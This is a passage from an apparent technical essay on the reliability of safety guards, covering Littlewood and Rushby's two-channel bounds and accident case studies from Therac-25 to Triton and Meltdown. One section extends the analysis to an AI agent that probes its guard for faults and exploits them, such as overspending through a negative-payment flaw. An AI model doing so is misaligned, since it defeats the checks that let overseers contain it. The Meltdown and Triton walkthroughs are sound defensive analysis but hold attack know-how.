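where θA and θB are the chances that programs written in the same ways as A and B would fail on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both. It could be negative if two teams worked so differently that each found the other's hard demands easy, but an assessor has no reliable way to establish that for a particular pair.

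### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which multiplying probabilities works. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, whose protection system one of them had helped to assess in the early 1990s. Sizewell B has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the target was a probability of failure on demand of at most 10⁻³. The secondary system does much less and is hardwired, meaning it uses fixed circuits instead of software.

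Both systems protect the reactor, but this calculation treats the primary as the main system and the secondary as its guard. Littlewood and Rushby asked how likely the main system is to fail on a randomly chosen demand, and how likely the guard is to be imperfect, meaning that its design would make it fail on at least one demand. They left out components that wear out, which engineers can account for separately.

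The derivation has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if the main system and the guard fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect guard never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the main system fails and the guard is imperfect.
3. An imperfect guard might still work on this demand. Littlewood and Rushby make the worst assumption, that it fails whenever the main system does. This gives P(system fails) ≤ P(main system fails and guard is imperfect).
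4. These two events are independent, so P(system fails) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(guard is imperfect).

Step 4 is valid because a guard's imperfection does not vary from one demand to the next. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, explain this with two urns. The first holds a ball for every demand the plant could make, colored black if the main system fails on that demand. The second holds a ball for every guard that a similar team could have built by the same process, colored black if the guard is imperfect. Each demand is a draw from the first urn, building the guard is a draw from the second, and the color of one ball does not affect the color of the other.

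The main system and the guard face the same demand, and a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so their failures cannot be assumed to be independent. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by giving an imperfect guard no credit at all, which means it no longer matters which demands would defeat it.

A proof that the guard meets its specification does not make it perfect in this sense. The three-line payment guard, for example, had a valid proof but was still imperfect.

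### How likely perfection is

The urn of possible guards is imaginary, but Knight and Leveson's experiment comes close to drawing from a real one. Students wrote 27 programs for the same task, each between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and 21 failed at least once. The probability of imperfection was therefore at least 78% for student programs that had passed 200 acceptance tests. For the coding agents it was at least 44%, because 21 of the 48 programs failed. At either figure, the bound is hardly lower than the main system's own failure rate.

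A real guard would get far more scrutiny than these programs, and it might be much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby think it credible that a guard with strong evidence from testing, analysis and proof would have a probability between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ of containing any fault that matters for safety. At 10⁻², only one in 100 guards built and checked in this way would have such a fault. They admit that nobody has experience of assessing this probability. Proved software gives reason for caution, since testers found faults in or around CompCert, lean-zip and all three distributed systems. But those were larger than most guards, and many of the faults would not have mattered for a safety task.

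Littlewood and Rushby say that if a test reveals a fault in the finished guard, the fault disproves the claim that the guard is perfect, and the developers must replace the whole guard. A developer who fixes the fault and keeps the old estimate ignores the evidence that the process produced a faulty guard.

### Common causes and claim limits

Step 4 also assumes that the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice, an assessor who sees the main system fail in tests may wonder whether anyone understood the requirements, and so trust the guard less too. A misunderstood requirement, or a sensor that both systems use, is a common cause. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a fault and assume that, if there is one, the system fails on every demand:

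P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P(main system fails) × P(guard is imperfect)

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, the main system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the guard has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect. The factor 1 − C is almost exactly 1, so the result is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one demand in 50,000. The guard makes the system about 50 times safer. But a better guard would add little:

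| Probability that the guard is imperfect | Upper limit on P(system fails) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ |

Once the guard's probability of imperfection is 10⁻², even a guard known to be perfect would only halve the calculated probability of failure. A simpler guard is less likely to be imperfect, but simplicity doesn't remove the risk from a shared sensor or from a requirement that both teams misread. Money for further simplification would be better spent on a separate sensor.

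The value of C in this example comes from a claim limit, the lowest failure probability that an assessor will accept however strong the evidence. According to Littlewood and Rushby, British assessors commonly set a limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, and guidance for British civil nuclear plants recommends 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby thought 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for two systems that share almost nothing, but they chose 10⁻⁵ so that C would also cover any remaining link between an assessor's doubts about the main system and doubts about the guard.

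Zhao and colleagues cite a less modest claim, that the combined safety systems of a proposed British reactor would have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. A calculation with a common-cause term of 10⁻⁵ could not support that figure, however good the individual systems were, because the total cannot be lower than that term.

### What testing can support

The main system's failure rate can come from statistical testing, in which engineers draw demands at random with the same frequencies as in real use. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, its chance of surviving n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴, the tester needs enough demands without a failure to bring that chance down to 1%:

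(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ = 0.01, so n ≈ 46,000

The number of demands needed in testing is about 4.6 divided by the target probability of failure, so a target of 10⁻³ needs 4,600 demands and 10⁻⁵ needs 460,000. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit at about 10⁻⁴, which needs 46,000. A nuclear reactor might need its protection system twice a year, so 46,000 real demands would take 23,000 years. Engineers therefore have to simulate them.

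The same ratio applies to systems that run continuously. Regulators want some flight-control functions to fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or more than 500,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates, with or without multiple versions of the software. They add that experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at these rates.

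A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, lists the conditions for a valid test result. The software must stay the same throughout, the test conditions must match future use exactly, and the tester must detect every failure. Meeting these conditions approximately is not enough, because a small change in inputs can make software behave very differently.

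The number of tests a guard needs depends only on the target failure probability and the confidence level, not on the guard's simplicity. The 40-line shutdown handler needs 46,000 rehearsals to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, as would a 100,000-line system. At one a minute, that takes 32 days. A small guard has an advantage only because someone can also inspect it or prove it correct.

Testing is weak evidence that a program is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report from earlier work that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests need not increase confidence in its perfection. The program might have a tiny failure rate, which would produce the same record.

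They therefore propose the idea of a quasi-perfect guard, whose failure probability is below some small number ε. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − q) + P(main system fails) × q

where q is the probability that the guard is not quasi-perfect. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives a 99% chance that the guard never fails in service.

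This makes the claim about the guard easier to test, but it can give a much weaker bound. With the earlier values of 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻² for q, the new bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ before adding common causes, compared with 10⁻⁵ originally. An ε of 10⁻⁶ would lower it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but establishing that value of ε by testing alone would take 4.6 million demands.

### Confidence in the numbers

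Assessors are also unsure of the probabilities they put into the formula. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) proves a rule for handling this doubt, which Littlewood and Rushby sum up as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the main system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁵, and 95% confident that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻². The assessor can then be at least 90% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁷. The rule holds even if the two doubts are related, for example because the same consultant wrote both reports.

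But the 10% of doubt matters a great deal, because the assessor hasn't said how likely failure is if the claims are wrong. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that the main system always fails and the guard is certainly imperfect, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be about 0.05. The same beliefs therefore support both "90% sure that it is below one in ten million" and "possibly one in twenty". A safety report that gives only the first figure could badly mislead its readers.

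An assessor can narrow this gap by ruling out extreme values. If the assessor is certain that the main system's failure probability is below 10⁻³ and the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻¹, the worst case falls from 0.05 to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. (Littlewood and Povyakalo give 10⁻⁵, apparently because of an error in an exponent.) The improvement depends entirely on that certainty.

In *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, Popov (2021) criticizes the assumption that an imperfect guard fails whenever the main system does. That assumption implies that the guard's failure probability is either zero or at least as high as the main system's. Popov thinks it would be hard to argue that anyone could plausibly believe this.

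The assumption also leads to wrong conclusions when evidence comes in. Suppose the main system fails and the guard steps in. Under the assumption, an imperfect guard would have failed too, so the assessor has to conclude from this one success that the guard is certainly perfect. Popov shows that the assumptions remain cautious as long as neither part fails, but that the predictions may become too optimistic after a failure.

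Popov also warns against recording only whether the whole system failed. If the guard fails on a demand that the main system handles correctly, the overall record shows a success, even though this failure proves the guard imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby's bound is still sound as an estimate made before any failures. After a failure, an assessor needs separate records for the two parts and a more realistic model of the guard.

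### The price of false alarms

All of these figures concern failures of omission, where the guard doesn't act when it should. An extra guard also adds failures of commission, where it stops the main system unnecessarily. These can be much more frequent, because real demands are rare but the guard has to decide continually whether to act. A guard that checks twice a second makes 63 million decisions a year. If it wrongly acted on one in a million, it would cause 63 false shutdowns a year.

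Littlewood and Rushby compare the two kinds of failure by multiplying the rate of each by the harm it causes. With the values from their example and a reactor that has two demands a year, the guard lowers the rate of missed shutdowns from 2 in 1,000 years to 4 in 100,000 years, so it prevents about one every 500 years. If the guard also has a one in 100 chance of a fault that causes one false shutdown a year, it adds an average of one false shutdown every 100 years, or about five for each missed shutdown it prevents. This is worthwhile for a nuclear reactor, where a missed shutdown does vastly more harm than a false one.

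In an aircraft, an unnecessary intervention can be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was rolling that fast. The monitor reset a data connection, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its specification, so a lower probability of imperfection would not have helped.

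Designers can go too far in avoiding false alarms. That is probably why a computer on an Airbus A340 ignored a low-fuel warning in 2005, when the plane's engines ran short of fuel.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a monitor with a 10⁻³ probability of imperfection would be good enough to catch most failures of omission. If false alarms have serious consequences, they want the probability that the monitor has faults that cause them to be as low as 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻³ if testing has also shown that false alarms would be rare. It can therefore be harder to justify letting a guard intervene than to justify relying on it to catch failures.

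### A main system that looks for the guard's faults

Littlewood and Rushby's argument is about main systems that fail by accident. The following calculation extends it to a main system that can search for faults in its guard, which their paper does not consider.

The independence in step 4 depends on the main system behaving the same way whether or not the guard has a fault. An AI agent behind the three-line payment guard might try a negative payment, notice that the guard approves it, and then overspend. With a correct guard, it would have found no such flaw and stayed within its budget. The agent overspends because the guard is faulty, so the two events are not independent. Similarly, the false proof of a contradiction in Lean combined two unrelated bugs to get past both checkers.

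Without independence, the calculation has to use the probability that the main system fails given that the guard is imperfect:

P(main system fails and guard is imperfect) = P(guard is imperfect) × P(main system fails, given an imperfect guard)

If the main system finds and uses every fault, the last factor is 1. The bound then rises to C + P(guard is imperfect), which is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻² in the example, or about one in 100. That is about 500 times higher than 2 × 10⁻⁵.

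The main system's tested failure rate of 10⁻³ no longer caps the result at about 10⁻³, because it is not a true limit on how often the main system does harm. It was measured on ordinary demands, and a main system that behaves well until it finds a fault in the guard would pass those tests. The 46,000 demands are similarly weak evidence about the guard, because they no longer represent real use once the main system chooses the guard's inputs.

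One in 100 is a worst case, since the main system may miss a fault or have no reason to use it. If it finds and exploits one guard fault in ten, the bound is about 10⁻³, which is still 50 times worse than before. C may rise as well, because a main system that searches for weaknesses in the guard can also look for them in the sensors, files and other mechanisms the two share.

The one in 100 is the chance that the guard's design is faulty, not the chance that any one attempt gets past it. Once an attacker gets past a faulty guard, the same attack may work every time. If a company runs the same guard on 1,000 servers, there is a 99% chance that none of them are vulnerable and a 1% chance that all of them are.

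A simpler guard helps more in this case than it did against accidents. Lowering the probability of imperfection from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ improved the earlier result by less than half, because C dominated. Against a main system that looks for faults, the same change lowers the bound almost tenfold, provided C stays at 10⁻⁵.

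## Guards defeated by their interfaces, assumptions or surroundings

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that its predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that led to the deaths at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20, hardware interlocks, which prevent an action unless some condition holds, limited the error's effects.

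The machines could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray mode used a much stronger electron beam, because metal parts in the beam's path absorbed most of it. In Tyler, an operator typed x for X-rays, then quickly corrected it to e for electrons. Part of the software missed the correction because it was still setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. The machine moved the metal out of the way but kept the strong beam, and the patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

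On a Therac-20, the same typing could trip a protective circuit, usually blowing a fuse. The circuit responded to the state of the machine and cut the beam directly, and no software fault could switch it off.

According to Leveson's *Safeware*, the manufacturer, AECL, decided not to duplicate all of these mechanisms on the Therac-25. AECL's safety analysis gave every kind of software event the same failure rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, and justified this by the software's past performance (*Safety analysis of the Therac-25*). Experience with the Therac-20 would have been even less informative, because its interlocks reduced a potentially lethal fault to a maintenance problem. Leveson and Turner warn that engineers often assume reused software is safe because it has run for so long. The same assumption contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996.

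We know about the Therac-20's success only because people were looking into the Therac-25. Leveson's *Medical Devices* points out that even the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated. The five failures below can't show how often simple guards fail, because investigators write reports about accidents, not blown fuses, and nobody counted the times similar guards worked.

The argument from simplicity depends on four claims: the guard meets its specification (claim 1), the specification captures the hazard (claim 2), the guard receives true information and its commands are carried out unaltered (claim 3), and its surroundings are as assumed (claim 4). The failures came mostly from claims 2, 3 and 4 being false, but small size makes only claim 1 easier to check.

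### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A relief valve is a simple guard that should close again when the pressure falls. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as expected but then failed to close, and cooling water escaped from the reactor system.

The operators had a backup, a block valve in the same pipe that they could close from the control room, but they first had to know that the relief valve was open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the plant had installed an indicator light after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier. The light showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

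| Signal to the valve | Valve's position | Position the light implied |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open |
| Close | Closed | Closed |
| Close | Stuck open | Closed |

The light was accurate when the valve worked but wrong when the valve stuck open, which was the problem that had led the plant to install the light. A technician could have tested the light on a working valve any number of times without finding the fault.

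Other instruments contradicted the light. BTW Media lists an unusually hot drain pipe, rising radiation in the reactor building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But no instrument combined these readings to show the valve's position, and the operators did not close the block valve for about two hours and 22 minutes. Meanwhile, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The President's Commission also blamed poor training and a series of bad decisions for turning what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

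The light met its specification, so claim 1 held. Claim 3 failed because the operators needed to know the valve's position and the light showed only the command sent to it. A simpler light would not have helped, since a lamp on a control circuit is already about as simple as an instrument can be. Measuring the position requires an extra sensor and a cable to a hot and sometimes radioactive part of the plant. After the accident, the NRC required plants to detect either the position of such valves or the flow in the pipe downstream of them.

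The 40-line shutdown handler has the same weakness, because its log records that it sent the order to end the agent's process but not whether the process ended.

### The low-fuel warning on an Airbus A340

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340-600 flying from Hong Kong to London was over the Netherlands when one of its four engines lost power. Twelve minutes later, another began to fail. Both engines had run out of fuel, although the aircraft still had about 27 tonnes on board.

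Each engine on this type of aircraft normally draws fuel from its own tank in the wing. Two fuel computers refill these tanks from others in the wings, body and tail. One computer is the master, and the other should take over if the master becomes the less healthy of the two. The guard was the fuel data concentrator, which collects readings from the tanks. It could send a single low-fuel signal when the fuel in an engine's tank fell to a fixed volume, without relying on the fuel computers' calculations. A separate warning computer controlled which alerts reached the pilots.

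The times below come from the reconstruction by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), except for the time of the backup signal, which is an estimate based on how fast the tank was emptying.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19:34 | Automatic fuel transfer stops |
| 19:41 | Tank 1 falls to the level at which it should refill, and a first warning is due |
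| 01:28 | A warning is due because fuel from the tail tank has not moved forward |
| 02:28 | A warning is due because fuel from the outer tanks has not moved inward |
| 02:58 | Tank 1 falls to 1,000 kg, and the master's low-fuel warning is due |
| About 03:05 | Tank 1 falls to between 704 and 840 kg, and the backup low-fuel signal is due |
| 03:28 | Tank 1 is empty, and engine 1 loses power shortly afterwards |
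| 03:40 | Tank 4 is empty, and engine 4 begins to lose power |
| 04:10 | The aircraft lands in Amsterdam |

The pilots received none of these warnings. The master computer could calculate what to do, but it had probably lost its connections to the pumps and valves, as well as its data lines to the warning computer, so it could not send commands or warnings. The other computer did not take over, probably because an earlier fault had given it a lower health score. The AAIB could not establish exactly what had gone wrong, partly because the fuel computers stored only the last eight faults and had overwritten the earlier ones. Both computers later passed their tests on the ground.

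The backup signal should have given enough warning, since at the rate tank 1 was emptying it would have come 20 to 25 minutes before the engine stopped. But the warning computer accepted this signal only if both fuel computers had failed. One was still sending fuel quantities, so the warning computer ignored the signal. No recording shows that the concentrator sent the signal, but the AAIB inferred from the design that it would have.

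The concentrator therefore had correct information and very probably worked as intended. Claim 3 failed at its output, because the fuel computers had priority over the guard. The AAIB does not explain why the designers gave them priority. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that they wanted to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer has data from more sensors and can judge the fuel level more accurately. If so, the designers reduced failures of commission by making the guard depend on the system it was supposed to check. The guard was then useless when the main system had mostly failed but still appeared to be working.

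Another guard was a checking processor in each fuel computer, which calculated the fuel level by a different method. If an expected low-fuel warning did not appear on the computer's output, the processor was supposed to shut the output down and let the other computer take control. An ordinary programming error left it unable to do so, which is a failure of claim 1.

The pilots were not a reliable backup either. They brought up the fuel page six times between about 21:00 and 03:02, for about 12 seconds at most each time. The total quantity looked right because no fuel had leaked. The numbers for the nearly empty tanks stayed green because only the master could send the command to turn them amber. Early in the flight, the pilots had seen a fault message about one of the fuel computers, but crews on this type could expect such a message on about half of their flights. Maintenance staff usually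 reset the computer and took no further action if it passed a test.

A simpler concentrator probably wouldn't have helped, because its warning was already a single on-off signal. Airbus instead added wiring from the concentrators to the warning computers and changed the warning software so that either source could trigger an alert. Simplicity did matter in the connection between the guard and the pilots, where the new rule is simpler because the backup no longer has to wait for evidence that both fuel computers have failed.

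A low level in an engine's tank is a late sign of trouble in the fuel system, so Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This could have raised an alarm almost eight hours before the engine stopped, and it seems unlikely to cause many false alarms. The monitor would be more complicated than a level switch, since it would have to compare several tanks and check the distribution against what is acceptable at each stage of a flight. It would still be much simpler than the computers that move the fuel.

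The AAIB also wanted regulators to require a low-fuel warning that does not depend on the normal fuel system. European rules already required one for small airplanes and all helicopters, but not for large airliners. The FAA had proposed such a rule for airliners in 1987, after five incidents in which aircraft lost power on all engines, but it withdrew the proposal in 2002. After the A340 incident, the European regulator agreed to work on a rule. The FAA declined to review existing aircraft.

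### A rule for being on the ground

Besides its wheel brakes, an airliner uses two devices to slow down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift, pressing the wheels onto the runway. Thrust reversers direct engine thrust forward. Both are dangerous if they deploy in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and all 223 people on board died.

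The Airbus A320 therefore had a guard that blocked these devices until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor can detect "on the ground" directly, so the designers defined it through the main landing gear:

- The spoilers could deploy if the struts on both sides were compressed, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers could deploy only if the struts on both sides were compressed.

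A strut counted as compressed only if it carried at least 6,300 kg. A separate rule for the wheel brakes required the wheels to have spun up to a reference speed.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The wind had turned and was behind them. They banked right to counter a crosswind, and the right wheels touched down first, 770 meters along a 2,800-meter runway.

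The guard did not yet register the aircraft as landed. Leyman (1996) estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, but compressing both struts took 12.6 tonnes. Even with the wings level, the spoilers and reversers would have been delayed about four seconds while the aircraft slowed down. The alternative condition for the spoilers was not met either, because the tires were sliding on a layer of water and didn't spin up.

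The left strut registered contact nine seconds after the right one, at 1,525 meters. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 meters past it. Two of the 70 people on board died.

This was a failure of commission, since the guard blocked the reversers and spoilers when it should have allowed them. The sensors were accurate and the logic followed its specification. Claim 2 failed because the specification was wrong: an aircraft can be on a runway without a heavy load on both struts. An engineer could equally say that claim 4 failed, because the rule would have worked if aircraft always landed level and at close to normal speed.

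The designers' assumption about speed also depended on a manual they didn't control. Leyman calculated that the rule worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of eight. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left three. Flight 2904 was 29 knots above the normal speed as it crossed the start of the runway.

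Leyman also calculated the distance the aircraft would have needed to stop if one thing had been different. He assumed that 2,830 meters were available.

| Change | Stopping distance from the start of the runway |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| No sliding on water, but the same delay | 2,910 m |
| No delay from the guard | 2,745 m |
| Approach no more than 20 knots above normal | 2,700 m |

By these figures, a better rule would have kept the aircraft on the runway, but with only 85 meters to spare. In his discussion, Leyman gives a more comfortable figure of 2,510 meters for a better rule, but his table shows that it also assumes the tires did not slide. His model closely matches the known speed at the end of the runway, but he had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, so a margin of 85 meters is too small to establish whether the guard's rule made the difference. The official finding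 was that the crew's decisions caused the accident and that the braking design contributed to it. Leyman, who had worked with Airbus, thought it pointless to single out one cause.

The simplest alternative would have been to have no guard and connect the pilots' levers directly to the spoilers and reversers. That would have helped in Warsaw but brought back the danger of a reverser opening in flight. The Airbus A330 and A340 used a different rule, which required one main landing gear and the nose gear to be on the ground. This rule is no simpler than the A320's but better suits a landing on one side. Flight 2904's nose wheel touched down at 1,028 meters, so under that rule the spoilers could have started to deploy about 500 meters earlier.

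Investigators also noted that the crew could not override the guard, and recommended that Airbus consider an emergency override. Leyman heard informally that Airbus instead added logic that partly reduces lift as soon as the aircraft touches down. With less lift, more weight rests on the struts and they compress sooner, which makes the guard's old assumption more likely to be true.

### Triton

Nobody attacked the Therac-20's interlocks, the valve light or the A320's ground rule. In 2017, however, attackers targeted a guard itself, a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, which became known as Triton, was the first that investigators had found in such a controller.

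The plant used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. These small, specialized computers are meant to shut the process down if, for example, a pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. They are separate from the control system that runs the plant day to day, and much simpler. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on the result, so one broken processor can't cause a wrong decision. The design was certified for SIL 3, the second-highest safety level.

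The controllers accept new programs from the workstation engineers use to configure them. The attackers gained remote access to that workstation and ran a program there that communicated with the controllers just as the normal engineering software does. The program then used a previously unknown flaw in the controllers' built-in software to install code with full control over the machine. The attackers could then have disabled the shutdown logic while everything still looked normal.

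Each controller had one more defense, a physical key switch that blocks new programs when set to RUN and lets them load when set to PROGRAM. Somebody had left the keys in the PROGRAM position.

The attack came to light because it accidentally shut down part of the plant, first in June and again in August. Each time, a check found that the three processors no longer held matching code, and some controllers went into a safe state. Staff took the first shutdown for an equipment fault, and only the second led them to the malware. In 2022 US prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defense ministry research institute over the attack.

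The guard could be altered here, contrary to part of claim 3, because claim 4 was also false. The design relied on only authorized engineers reaching the workstation and on someone turning the key back after each change. Voting is designed for processors that fail one at a time, so it offered little protection against attackers who could send the same code to all three. The SIL 3 rating covers accidental faults, so it did not measure the chance that someone would replace the program.

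The attackers also made it more likely that the guard and the main system would fail together. According to FireEye, the security company that published the first analysis, the attackers had a foothold in the plant's ordinary control system before they reached the safety controllers. They could have used the control system to create dangerous conditions and kept the safety controllers from shutting the plant down. An engineer who multiplied the two systems' failure rates would have missed this common cause.

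Making the safety program shorter would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker can replace a short program as easily as a long one. A simpler kind of guard, such as the hardwired secondary system at Sizewell B, could have stopped it because it has no program to replace over a network. Such a guard is expensive to change, which is why plant operators like programmable controllers. The key switch on these controllers was a compromise, and it would probably have stopped the attack if someone had turned it to RUN.

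### Meltdown and Spectre

Software guards also depend on the processor. In January 2018, several research groups disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of attack that leak data across boundaries the processor is supposed to enforce.

When a program asks for memory that belongs to the operating system's kernel, the processor is meant to refuse. This check is one of the simplest guards in a computer, and nearly all other software security rests on it. But a fast processor doesn't wait for each check to finish. It runs ahead, and if the check fails, it discards the results. Meltdown exploited what was left behind:

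1. The program asks for a secret byte of kernel memory.
2. The processor fetches the byte and carries on with the next instructions before it has acted on the permission check.
3. One of these instructions uses the byte to choose an entry in a table of 256 entries that belongs to the program. If the byte is 83, the processor loads entry 83 into its cache, a small store of recently used data.
4. The processor acts on the failed check and discards the results. The program never receives the byte, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
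5. The program measures how long it takes to read each entry. Entry 83 arrives much faster than the others, so the byte must be 83.

The researchers could read kernel memory at up to about 500 kilobytes a second by repeating these steps. Meltdown affected most Intel processors of the time and a few others.

Spectre, which affected almost all fast processors, exploits the way a processor predicts which instructions will come next. Suppose a program contains the check "if i is less than 16, read entry i of the table". An attacker first supplies many values below 16, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies a much larger number. Before the check is resolved, the processor reads memory far beyond the table and leaves a trace of it in the cache. The attacker can then learn the data by timing memory accesses, even though the check is correct and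 a proof that the program never returns data from outside the table would still be valid.

The guards received accurate requests and answered them correctly. Claim 4 failed because their designers assumed that a discarded instruction leaves no useful trace, which processor manuals did not guarantee. The manuals describe the results of instructions but contain little about how long they take, so a processor could conform to its manual and still leak.

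Meltdown did not contradict seL4's confidentiality theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover timing channels. The theorem assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. "We know this not to be the case," seL4 states. The proofs of functional correctness and integrity do not need this assumption. But someone who relied on seL4 to keep secrets on an affected Intel processor had much the same problem as a Linux user, even though seL4 was thousands of times smaller than Linux.

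Shrinking the kernel could not remove the leak, because the leak came from the processor beneath it. A simpler processor would have helped. The Raspberry Pi computers of the time were not vulnerable to either attack because their processors did not run ahead in this way, but they were also much slower than a desktop computer.

The main fix for Meltdown was to remove almost all kernel memory from a program's address map while the program runs, so that the processor has nothing secret to fetch. Linux and Windows did this, and seL4 gained an option for it on affected processors. The change often slowed programs that call the operating system. Spectre was harder to fix, and developers responded with several separate measures. For example, compilers insert instructions at sensitive points to stop the processor from guessing, and browsers put different websites into separate processes.

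### Time protection in seL4

Heiser and several colleagues tried a more general solution, which they called time protection. Ordinary memory protection stops one program from changing or reading another's data. Time protection is meant to stop one program from affecting how long another program's operations take. Their experimental version of seL4, which they presented in 2019, did this in three ways:

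- **Dividing the shared cache.** The address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it. The kernel gives each group of programs memory that maps to its own part. Each group also gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because a shared copy would leave traces of one group's kernel calls that another could detect.
- **Clearing the rest.** A processor core also has smaller stores that the kernel can't divide, such as its fastest cache and its records for predicting instructions. The kernel clears these each time it switches from one group to another.
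- **Hiding the clearing time.** Clearing takes longer if the last program has changed a lot of data, and the next program could measure the difference. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time has passed before it lets the next program start.

The kernel can block leaks between groups, including some nobody has discovered yet, because it removes shared state regardless of how an attacker might use it. This doesn't prevent every Spectre attack. If a browser runs two websites' code in the same group, the kernel doesn't separate them.

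The kernel can clear only what the processor lets it clear. On the Intel processors that the researchers tested, some leaks remained because no instruction reset all of the hidden state. The group later worked with hardware designers who added such an instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor, and in measurements it closed the channels they tested with little slowdown. They have also worked on proving that a kernel with these mechanisms prevents timing leaks. Such a proof needs the new assumption that the processor's instructions clear or divide everything that affects timing. Anyone using the kernel on a commercial chip has to get that assurance from the manufacturer, because they cannot get it by reading the kernel's code.

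## Shutdown handlers and tripwires

Engineers can separately check a tripwire and the shutdown handler it triggers, but the two prevent harm only if they work in sequence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the same sequence for AI agents, in which monitoring detects worrying behavior and triggers automated safeguards or human review.

Suppose an agent does something dangerous 10,000 times. The tripwire detects nine out of ten of these events, and the handler fails on one shutdown order in 10,000. The tripwire then misses 1,000 events, and the handler fails on about one of the other 9,000. A perfect handler would reduce the total from about 1,001 failures to 1,000.

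However, that handler is already very reliable, and someone has to establish that it is. Doing so can be expensive, as a Canadian utility found in the late 1980s.

### A stop function that cost $18 million to verify

The Darlington nuclear plant in Ontario has two independent systems that can each shut down a reactor. They were the first in Canada with shutdown logic entirely in software, whereas the secondary system at Sizewell B is hardwired. Their computers read sensors and send a go or no-go signal. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, an engineer who worked on the verification, describes mostly simple calculations, such as whether a scaled reading lies between two limits, surrounded by various self-checks. One system had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and the other 13,000 lines of Pascal.

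The utility, Ontario Hydro, had tested the software extensively by the time the regulator raised concerns in 1987. But many design documents didn't exist, and nobody had an agreed, measurable definition of acceptable safety software. The regulator asked David Parnas, a software engineering researcher, for advice. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the review he proposed:

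1. The utility and the reactor's manufacturer wrote tables of what each system should do, using the existing documents and the knowledge of reactor experts.
2. A team of analysts read the code and wrote a table for each subprogram, giving its outputs in terms of its inputs.
3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and worked out whether each difference affected the system's behavior.
4. The regulator went through the results with the utility and the manufacturer in a meeting led by an independent consultant.

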